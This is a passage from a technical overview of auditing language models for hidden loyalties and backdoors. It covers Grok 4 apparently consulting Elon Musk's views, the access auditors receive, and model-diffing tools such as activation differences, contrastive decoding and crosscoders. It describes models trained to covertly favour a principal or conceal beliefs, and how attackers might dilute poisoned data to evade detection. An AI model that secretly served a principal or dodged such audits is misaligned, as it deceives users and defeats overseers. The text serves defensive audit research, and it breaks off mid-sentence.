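# Reference models and training data in audits for hidden loyalties

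## What is a hidden loyalty, and what can an auditor be given to look for one?

A hidden loyalty is a disposition, trained into an AI model, to advance one particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who use, operate or inspect the model. The actor it serves, called the principal, could be a government, a company, an executive at the firm that built the model, or anyone else able to interfere in its training. The concern is mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments and firms use these models to write code, analyse intelligence and research policy, and a slight but steady lean toward one party in that work could benefit that party greatly without anyone else noticing.

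Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the same thing a "secret loyalty". They define it as a disposition that someone has caused on purpose, that favours a specific actor, and that nobody has disclosed to operators, auditors or users. Non-disclosure matters because if a developer's published specification says the model should favour the developer, customers can object and regulators can act. Kwon and colleagues think governance and market pressure could possibly deal with such open loyalties. Those pressures don't reach a secret loyalty, so someone has to find it by technical means.

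The paper classifies loyalties on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows. It runs from a loyalty that activates only on a trigger the attacker chose, such as a password, to one that has the model check every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful. A coding assistant that inserts a specific security flaw when it sees a password is narrow on both dimensions, while one that looks for openings in all its work and picks a different way to exploit each is broad on both. A model could also be narrow in activation and broad in action, for example if it did nothing until it recognised the password and then used its own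 judgment.

Security researchers already study the narrowest case, a model with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, which they call a backdoored model. They have methods for finding the backdoor, but Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, explains why those methods may not carry over to broader loyalties. Neural Cleanse, which works on classifiers, computes for each possible label the smallest change to an input that will make the classifier choose that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, that change is probably the trigger, which the defender can find this way without knowing in advance what to look for. The method depends on a shortcut from trigger to response. An attacker who instils a broad loyalty specifies a goal ("advance X's interests") and leaves the model to work out what serves it, so there may be no stable shortcut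 to find. Kwon grants that a loyalty activated by a password poses the same initial problem as an ordinary backdoor, though the password activates a much wider range of behaviour.

It is unsettled how far along these dimensions anyone can get today. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be narrowly loyal to one politician. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations, though they thought this might change soon.

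### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The closest thing to a deployed example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released in July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Its displayed reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". This did not happen every time. In another user's run, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

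The obvious place to look for a cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Willison got the model to print it and found no mention of Musk, though it did ask for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. He guessed that the model looked up Musk's views because it "knew" that it was xAI's product and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI said it had spotted and mitigated the issue, and it added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

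If that account is right, Grok 4 had no hidden loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because nobody put the deference there deliberately. But other explanations would fit the same transcripts. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that favouring the chief executive may have been a good proxy for whatever the training rewarded, in which case the model acquired the loyalty by accident. A deliberately inserted loyalty could look the same from outside. To tell the two apart, an auditor would want to know when in training the habit appeared and which examples, if any, encouraged it, but outsiders had neither piece of information. xAI had not even published a system card, the technical description that usually accompanies a new model, according to the Daily Herald's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before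 answering questions*. Outsiders learned of the behaviour only because Grok 4 displays its searches.

### How a model is trained, and where a loyalty could enter

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. It takes text that has been cut into short pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program writes a reply by repeatedly drawing a token from these output probabilities. The calculation passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The activations change with every prompt, but the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further.

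Training adjusts a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the computing, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant by training it on example conversations to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that earn a reward. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is often called the base model. Poisoned data, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as the main route for an attacker, can enter at either stage.

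Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a smaller set of examples. Often the trainer leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them, a low-rank adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the corrected grid is

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where B is a tall thin grid with r columns, A is a short wide one with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. The saving is large. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers; an adapter for it with r = 16 holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The trainer can ship the adapter separately or add it into W for good, and after that the file has the same size and layout as before. The strength is adjustable as well. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that scaling α by a factor between 0 and 1 gives the same result as averaging the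 original model with the altered one, so whoever installs a behaviour this way can also turn it down.

Researchers have no supply of real hidden loyalties to practise on, so they make their own. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to test whether a detection method finds it. An organism can differ from the real flaw it stands for. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published organisms, each fine-tuned to follow a secret decision rule. On average, these kept about 86 per cent of their base model's score for chat quality and 47 per cent of its score for natural-looking reasoning. When the researchers retrained them by a gentler method, most of the damage went away, and how well one common interpretability tool recovered the rule changed along with the organisms' general abilities. A success rate measured on organisms therefore depends partly on how they were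 trained. Whoever made an organism also still has the base model it started from, which an auditor may lack in a real audit.

### Knowledge and access

An affordance is anything someone gives an auditor to work with. Some affordances are knowledge, such as a tip about who the principal might be. Others are access to the weights, a checkpoint, or the training data. When a study reports how "well-equipped" auditors did, the term can refer to either kind, and the two kinds affect audits differently.

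Lamerton and Roger varied only what their auditors knew, and every auditor could only converse with the model. At the lowest of five levels, the auditor knew that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that these can include secret loyalties. At the next two levels, the auditor learned either the activation condition or the principal, and at the highest level, both. An auditor can guess some of this information. Joe Kwon points out that the list of actors who might plausibly want a loyal model and be able to make one is long but finite, so an auditor can go through the candidates one by one, though each requires an expensive battery of tests. But an auditor can't guess a checkpoint, and has to get access to such material from whoever holds it.

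The usual terms for access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities) and white-box access (everything inside the model, including the ability to fine-tune it). They add outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, including its training data. Later papers define the terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts checkpoints, training data and the whole training pipeline as white-box, and uses "grey-box" for a firm that has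 logs and system prompts from someone else's model but none of its internals. Because a promise of white-box access may not include reference models or training data, the two things that matter most here, it is safer to name the materials.

| Access | What the auditor holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A way to send prompts and read replies, sometimes with output probabilities | Interviews, staged scenarios, the same question asked about different candidate principals |
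| Weights | The suspect model itself | Reading activations, fine-tuning, private testing at any scale |
| Weights and an earlier checkpoint | The suspect model and a reference model to set beside it | Model diffing: comparing the two models' weights, activations or replies |
| Training data | The examples used in some or all stages | Searching for suspicious examples; training-data attribution, which estimates the examples behind a given behaviour |
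| Full training records | Data and checkpoints from every stage, with code, settings and logs of who changed what | Dating the loyalty, and checking that the data and checkpoints really belong to this model |

The table's order is approximate, because Casper and colleagues treat data as separate from the model's internals, and an auditor could well receive a dataset but no weights. Most outside auditors have the least access, shown at the top of the table. Black-box access is typical of third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and some investigators get less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions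 agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

More access does not necessarily improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models, and gave these detectors access to the models' internals one layer at a time, starting from the output. The first layer accounted for most of the improvement. Further layers did not always help with kinds of lie that the detectors had not trained on. The experiments only covered access to the inside of a single model, so they don't show what a second model or the training data would add ("data" in the experiments means the number of queries).

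### Why one model is often not enough

An auditor who has only the suspect model must decide whether it is abnormal, but a hidden loyalty may not look abnormal. Every language model has absorbed opinions about well-known people, companies and states, and treats some more favourably than others for innocent reasons. A narrow loyalty is even harder to notice. On ordinary prompts, the output probabilities of Lamerton and Roger's models were almost identical to those of the original models.

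Suppose an assistant recommends a certain defence contractor in 30 per cent of its answers about procurement. That could be sound advice if the contractor is large and good. If the checkpoint from before post-training recommended it in 12 per cent, something in post-training raised the rate. The auditor then has a lead but not proof, because post-training changes many things for honest reasons. Training data lets the auditor look for the cause directly. An auditor who finds a few hundred documents that praise the contractor and teach the model to steer buyers toward it hardly needs to know the normal rate of recommendation. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team restricted to queries did not. Data and logs can also provide evidence about intent, which the Grok 4 transcripts did not settle.

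Both kinds of evidence normally come from the developer, which is a problem because Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders inside AI projects as the people most likely to instil a loyalty. Comparing models requires a clean reference, meaning a checkpoint from before the loyalty was instilled. If somebody planted the loyalty during pretraining, the base model may have it too, and it may not show up as a difference between the models. A search of the training data is only reliable if the data is complete. The poisoned examples may be a tiny fraction of the whole, and if someone has removed them before handing over the rest, even a perfect search won't find them.

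## What does subtracting a clean checkpoint from a suspect model reveal?

If an auditor does get a clean reference, the simplest way to use it is to subtract it from the suspect model. Whatever the two models share should cancel, leaving only what the training in between changed, for honest or dishonest reasons. This works surprisingly well on models trained for one narrow purpose, where an automated auditor can often name the subject of the training from unrelated text. It is much less clear that a real loyalty would leave such a plain trace.

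### Weights, activations and output probabilities

An auditor who has both models can subtract the clean model's weights from the suspect model's if the two share an architecture. The difference contains everything that the later training changed, and it doesn't depend on any prompt, so it includes even a loyalty that only a password triggers. But it consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can identify a disposition by reading them directly. If the trainer used a low-rank adapter, the difference is the correction (α/r)·BA, which is more compact but no easier to read. Some methods still work on the weight difference, for example by truncating it.

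Comparing activations also requires access to both models' internals. The auditor runs both models on the same text and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the same layer and token. Each difference is tied to a particular piece of text, which gives interpretability tools more information to use. Crosscoders are a more elaborate method that sorts the activations of both models into shared and model-specific features.

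Comparing output probabilities requires the least access. The auditor runs both models on the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to every possible next token, or the logits, the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed. A developer could supply these numbers without handing over any weights. The two models normally have to share a vocabulary of tokens. Perplexity differencing, a related technique, compares how well the two models predict whole passages.

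### The subtraction in miniature

Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers. On the opening words of some web page, the reference model computes (2, 1, 0) and the suspect model computes (2, 1, 3). Then

(2, 1, 3) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 3)

The 2 and the 1, which might encode that the text is in English and that it is a heading, cancel out. Only the third axis, which carries the loyalty, is left. The auditor can try to translate the difference, (0, 0, 3), into words. The auditor can also add it to the model's activations on some other text, which researchers call steering, and see how the output changes. If the activation there is (1, 4, 0), adding twice the difference gives (1, 4, 6), which pushes the model strongly toward whatever the third axis represents.

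Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a concept usually corresponds to a direction that involves many of them. Honest training also changes the other numbers, so the auditor is more likely to get something like (0.4, −0.2, 3). Averaging over many texts smooths out changes that vary from text to text, but it doesn't remove an honest change that is the same in every text, such as a new tone of voice.

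The arithmetic also assumes that meanings add and subtract as the numbers do, which is only roughly true in real models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with analogies such as "king minus man plus woman". The researchers calculated each sum from a model's activations and fed the result to a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words and is trained so that a second network can rebuild the activation from the description. With activations taken at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions named the right answer (here, "queen"), depending on which of four models the researchers used, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. But 45 to 78 per cent of the descriptions also mentioned the added word (here, "woman"). Results were patchy a few tokens later, and at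 one position no description named any of the words. These sums combined activations within a single model, so they are indirect evidence about subtracting one model from another.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned the subtraction into a working tool, the Activation Difference Lens. They start with 10,000 samples of general text unconnected with the fine-tuning, and run both models on the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer they take the difference between the activations and average it over all the samples, separately for each token position:

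δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ hⱼ(suspect, xᵢ) − hⱼ(reference, xᵢ) ]

Here hⱼ(suspect, xᵢ) is the suspect model's activation at token j of text xᵢ, and N is the number of texts. The result is five vectors, one for each position.

The auditor next translates each vector into tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for every token. Another method, Patchscope, gave better results. The auditor writes a prompt in which two words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a placeholder at the end. The auditor then swaps in a scaled copy of the difference vector at the placeholder. The model continues the copying pattern, so its predictions for the next token express the vector in words. For a small model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

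The tool then steers the suspect model by adding α·δ̄ⱼ to its activations at every token while the model answers 20 everyday prompts. The multiplier α is set to the highest value at which the text still makes sense. One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats purely from training on sequences of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

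The researchers tried the tool on 33 model organisms built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were fine-tuned on synthetic documents that asserted false facts, for instance about a drug approval or a Kansas abortion vote. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them misbehave more generally. Another six were trained to play a game in which they hide a secret word and give hints about it. The last, the cat model, is perhaps the closest to a hidden loyalty because it had an undisclosed preference, but none of the organisms served a principal.

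Patchscope produced relevant tokens for all of them. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning. Another language model judged which tokens were relevant using a description of the right answer, but an auditor would have to do this without one.

In a more realistic test, an auditing agent built on GPT-5 received the results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without any hint about its subject. Other agents did the same job without the tool. A grader scored each agent's answer from 1 to 5.

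| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the tool | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the tool | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Every prompt went to both models, including those from the agents without the tool. The table therefore shows how much the agents gained from a comparison of the two models' internals. It doesn't measure the benefit of having a reference model, because all the agents that could ask questions could put them to one.

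For the false-fact organisms, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the core topic, such as baking, and higher grades required particular facts. So in most cases the agent with the tool learned the topic of the training but few of the specific facts. That could still be a very good lead in a loyalty audit. If a politician's name dominates the tokens, the auditor knows to ask about that politician. But the same tokens might come from a model trained only on the politician's biography, and the auditor would need further tests to tell that model from a loyal one.

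Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the tool on three of the bad-advice organisms, where it scored higher on average than two newer tools that describe activations in words. It averaged 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and 2.67 for the natural language autoencoder. An agent that could only query the two models averaged 1.80. The autoencoder had been trained on single activations, so differences may be unfamiliar input for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further on differences from the hidden-word organisms, then tested it on organisms it had not trained on. The rate at which it named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for one model, but only from 5.9 to 10 per cent for another.

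An auditor may not be able to get the checkpoint from immediately before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues tested whether an older one would work by comparing ten of the false-fact organisms with the base model, so the difference also included all the ordinary post-training. The trace became fainter, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This is encouraging for auditors who only have a base model. The researchers also saw the result as a problem, because fine-tuning on one narrow subject should not mask the effects of all the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant.

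### Are the traces artificially strong?

Minder and colleagues suspect that their tool largely detects overfitting. The documents used to train a given organism were all about the same subject. A model can predict such documents a little better by shifting its activations toward that subject regardless of what it is reading, and training does not penalise it for doing so on other text.

They tested the idea by undoing the shift. While an organism read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the reference model's activation, and left the rest alone. In the three-number example, this changes the suspect's (2, 1, 3) back to (2, 1, 0). All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping with those predictions. Two of them became better at predicting general text, as expected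 if the shift was a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, but its activations had moved so far from the original's that replacing them along almost any direction did some harm.

If uniform data causes the trace, varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in general web text, up to two samples for every document. Even one sample for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. At equal parts, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. At two to one, steering toward the difference no longer made the output noticeably more like the fine-tuning documents, although a few relevant tokens remained in one of the models. The Llama model's trace fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This decline in learning was smaller in the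 other two models.

Minder and colleagues also looked at ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found that it left little or no trace. Models adapted to a specialist field fell between chat models and narrowly trained model organisms. The researchers concluded that narrow organisms may be poor stand-ins for realistic post-training, and they advised anyone making organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

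This objection is a serious problem for any claim about hidden loyalties. Someone who wants to instil a loyalty during post-training has no reason to train the model on loyal examples alone. They could mix those examples into the ordinary data, where they might well make up far less than the one-third share in the most diluted of these experiments. An attacker might do this without even trying to evade model diffing. But the loyalty also has to survive the dilution, and the Llama result suggests that it won't always survive intact.

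### Subtracting output probabilities

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* that Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which uses only output probabilities, did better than methods with more access to the model. They remove the formatting that marks a conversation, so that a chat model just continues the text it is given. They then prompt it with only an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". With so little context, the reference model's probabilities don't strongly favor any continuation, so even a modest effect of the fine-tuning can determine the subject.

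At each step, the method chooses the next token x from an adjusted distribution:

log p(x) = (1 + β) · log p_suspect(x) − β · log p_reference(x) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the method exaggerates the difference between the models. At β = 0, the text comes from the suspect model alone. At β = 1, the setting in the main experiments, each token's weight is the square of its probability in the suspect model divided by its probability in the reference.

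Suppose both models give the word "the" a probability of 0.30, while the suspect gives a company's name 0.05 and the reference gives it 0.001. The weight of "the" is 0.30²/0.30 = 0.30, and the weight of the company's name is 0.05²/0.001 = 2.5. The name was one-sixth as likely as "the" in the suspect model, but it is about eight times as likely in the adjusted distribution. To keep the division from promoting nonsense, a further rule discards any token whose probability in the suspect model is less than a tenth of the top token's. If "the" is the most likely token, the cut-off is 0.03, so the company's name is kept.

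Brzozowski and colleagues used Contrastive Decoding Diffing to generate 50 passages from each of 20 model organisms, made by training four models on five sets of false facts. The Activation Difference Lens had been tested on the same organisms. One language model summarised the passages and another graded the summary, giving a 4 or more only if it contained at least two specific details from the training. Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 organisms, while the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 overall under the same rules. In the published scores, Contrastive Decoding Diffing is ahead on 18 organisms, level on one and slightly behind on one where both methods failed. It recovered drug names, vote counts and physical measurements. On the smaller models it took 17 seconds on average, against about 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens.

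The grading favours a method that writes out passages over one that mainly indicates a topic, but the gap also appeared with less artificial training data. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on four existing datasets of reasoning problems, separately and combined. Their method identified the kind of reasoning in every case and picked out all four datasets in the combined model. The Activation Difference Lens scored 1 or 2 out of 5 throughout.

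The reference model contributed to this success, but how much it helped varied between experiments. For a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, sampling from the suspect alone (β = 0) scored 3.71, and adding the reference raised the score to 4.31. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the same change raised the score from 1.82 to 3.49. When the researchers dropped the cut-off rule, which suited the large model badly, the Qwen model scored 3.13 without the reference and up to 4.36 with it. It seems that much of the training of small, narrowly trained models can be recovered without any comparison, while the larger model needed the reference more.

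The passages also contained things nobody had meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output of all five sets of organisms, as a baking researcher in one and the chair of a drug advisory committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her. In four of the five sets, she appeared in 25 to 56 per cent of the documents and roughly 14 to 48 per cent of the passages. An auditor could use a recurring name as a search term for the training data, or as a clue to how someone produced the data. But how often something appears in the passages is a poor guide to how often it appears in the data. In the baking set, Dr Rodriguez was in only 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the passages.

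Contrastive Decoding Diffing needs both models' probabilities for every possible next token, so an interface that returns only the few most likely tokens is not enough. It also requires running the models without their chat formatting, which a developer would have to permit. The false-fact organisms were again narrow, so the overfitting objection applies to this method's scores as much as to those of the Activation Difference Lens.

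Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, took on the diluted organisms directly. Diff Mining doesn't generate any text. It runs both models over existing passages and, at each position, subtracts the reference's logits from the suspect's:

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_suspect(v, x) − ℓ_reference(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit for token v after text x. It notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and then ranks tokens by how often they made this list. A token can score highly while remaining far too unlikely for the model ever to write it. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture up to two parts general text to one part fine-tuning data, and an auditing agent did better with its results at every mixture too. Dilution therefore doesn't remove the trace altogether, and part of the earlier failure was a limitation of the tool. A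 mixture of one part in three is still a long way from a few poisoned examples in a large post-training set.

Real post-training would also produce many legitimate changes, which could make a loyalty harder to find. One version of Kocher and colleagues' method groups boosted tokens that rise together. On a model with false beliefs about baking and comments in computer code, it separated the baking words from the coding words, apart from a stray "Cake". Another group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. Such grouping could help an auditor set aside harmless formatting changes, although any commercial model would have far more than two topics.

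### Loyalties that activate rarely

Most of these comparisons used text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Whether a rarely active loyalty would show up on such text depends on how completely training confined it to its activation condition.

In the organisms that hide a secret word, the change was only partly confined to prompts from the game. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, in units where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. The median shift was between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts from the game, depending on the model, and between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts. The smaller shift was still enough for the autoencoder to name the secret word for most organisms from neutral prompts. It often did so at tokens before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks. The autoencoder also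 made some false reports, frequently mentioning "book" for organisms with quite different secrets. These were light, narrow fine-tunes, and some of the shift on neutral prompts may be the same overfitting that Minder and colleagues described.

A careful attacker could reduce the leakage by also training on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, which would push the model to keep its activations unchanged whenever the condition is absent. Averaging would then make the loyalty harder to detect. Suppose the loyalty adds 3 to the third axis in one text out of every thousand, and nothing in the others. The average difference is (0, 0, 0.003), which is probably too small to notice beside the honest changes. If the condition is a password that never occurs in the sample, the average is exactly zero. Subtracting outputs could have the same problem, since the politician-loyal models that Lamerton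 and Roger built had nearly the same output probabilities as the originals on ordinary prompts. Their activations could still have differed, because a change inside a model doesn't always affect its output.

Better-chosen text helps with some conditions. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been taught 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained to conceal these beliefs. With general web text, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better if they contain it. Switching to Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief that answers in Spanish score better if they mention a colour. Mathematics problems revealed a belief about expressing probabilities as odds. The passages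 only had to match the general subject or language of the belief. However, the researchers had a list of the beliefs to compare with the tokens. They matched "math" to a belief that answers should reassure users that mathematics can be difficult, which no auditor could have worked out from the token.

An auditor looking for a loyalty could use the same approach with passages about each plausible principal, or about procurement, elections and other matters where a principal's interests might be at stake. Diff Mining works well with about 1,000 passages of 30 tokens, so testing a long list of candidates would be practical. This would suit a loyalty that activates when its principal comes up, but not one triggered by an arbitrary password, because the auditor has no way to choose the right text. In that case, only the weight difference, of the three comparisons, is certain to contain the loyalty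 without the password, and it is also the hardest to interpret.

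## How do crosscoders compare two models, and what do they miss?

An average difference between two models' activations combines everything that training changed. Researchers built the crosscoder to separate these changes. It describes both models with a single list of features, each ideally representing one concept, and shows which features the models share and which only one has. An auditor could then search the features found only in the suspect model for one about a possible principal. Early crosscoders classified many concepts as new even though both models had them. Later versions mostly fixed this, but crosscoders still tend to miss changes that rarely appear, which may include a narrow loyalty.

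### Sparse autoencoders

A language model uses many more concepts than there are numbers in a layer's activation. It represents each concept as a direction and lets the directions overlap, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to separate these overlapping concepts. Its encoder converts an activation into a list of tens of thousands or more feature strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Its decoder stores one direction for each feature and rebuilds the original activation by adding these directions in proportion to the feature strengths. Training makes the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible while discouraging the use of many features at once, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Researchers call the stored directions a dictionary. They find out what a feature represents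 by reading the texts on which it is strongest or by steering the model with its direction. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so only some features match ideas that people recognise.

### One list of features, two decoders

A crosscoder's encoder reads the activations of both models on the same text. If h_ref(x) and h_sus(x) are the activations of the reference and suspect models on text x, the strength of feature j is

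fⱼ(x) = max(0, e_ref(j) · h_ref(x) + e_sus(j) · h_sus(x) + b(j))

Here e_ref(j) and e_sus(j) are lists of weights, b(j) is a constant, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The two models share this one strength, but each has its own decoder, with its own direction for the feature:

ĥ_ref(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · d_ref(j) + c_ref

ĥ_sus(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · d_sus(j) + c_sus

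Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_sus − ĥ_sus‖² + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (‖d_ref(j)‖ + ‖d_sus(j)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The squared terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

If the reference model has no use for a feature, training can shrink the feature's direction there to nothing. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

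R(j) = ½ · (1 + (‖d_sus(j)‖ − ‖d_ref(j)‖) / max(‖d_sus(j)‖, ‖d_ref(j)‖))

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, label a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if it scores 0.9 or more, as specific to the original model if it scores 0.1 or less, and as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

In the earlier example, the reference model computes (2, 1, 0) and the suspect model computes (2, 1, 3) on the same text. A good crosscoder might describe both with three features, for English text, headings and the loyalty, with strengths 2, 1 and 3. The English-text feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) in both models and the headings feature has (0, 1, 0) in both, so each scores ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5. The loyalty feature has the direction (0, 0, 1) in the suspect model and (0, 0, 0) in the reference, so it scores ½ · (1 + 1)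 = 1. A feature whose direction has length 1 in the suspect model and 0.5 in the reference would score 0.75 and get no label.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions separately, which makes it more likely that one of them will be exactly zero. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 0.1. Removing the shorter direction cuts the sum from 1.1 to 1, a reduction of 0.1. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, removing the shorter one would reduce it by only 0.005. In this example, removing the shorter direction therefore reduces the penalty about twenty times as much when the lengths are added separately.

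### Anthropic's first comparisons

In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which traces the idea of model diffing to an OpenAI team in 2018. Programmers review software by checking what has changed since the last version, and the hope was that safety reviewers could do the same with models. The crosscoder began as a way to follow one feature through the layers of a single model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it could also match features between models, even models from different families.

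Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the finished model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. A few were striking, including some in the base model for conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways Claude is trained to avoid. But the researchers said they had selected these examples and could not immediately interpret most of the features specific to one model. An auditor with this result would have thousands of candidate features to examine and would understand only a minority of them.

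Late the same year, another Anthropic group tried a different method. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder trained on a model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the autoencoder on the new training examples or on the new model's activations, and observed which features changed in each case. A large change in a feature was a clue to what the training had altered. This keeps each feature linked to its earlier version, a link that a crosscoder may lose if it represents the two versions as separate features. The method was aimed at sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears.

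### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model. They labelled 3,176 of their crosscoder's 73,728 features as specific to the chat model, but many of these made little sense. They traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which can produce false labels in two ways.

One problem is called complete shrinkage, where training sets a concept's direction in the reference model to zero even though that model uses the concept weakly. Suppose the concept has length 1 in the suspect model and 0.4 in the reference, its strength is 1, and λ is 1. Keeping the reference direction at 0.4 adds 0.4 to the penalty. Setting it to zero adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the error, so training sets it to zero. The feature then scores 1, although the true lengths would give it 0.8.

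The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. Suppose the concept has strength 3 and length 1 in both models. A single shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A pair of features, one with a direction only in the reference and one with a direction only in the suspect model, has the same penalty, 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The pair also rebuilds the activations equally well, so training may produce either. If it produces the pair, the concept looks new in the suspect model even though both models have it.

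Minder and colleagues devised a test for these errors, Latent Scaling. They take a feature that supposedly belongs only to the suspect model and ask how large a multiple of it best fits the activations of each model m:

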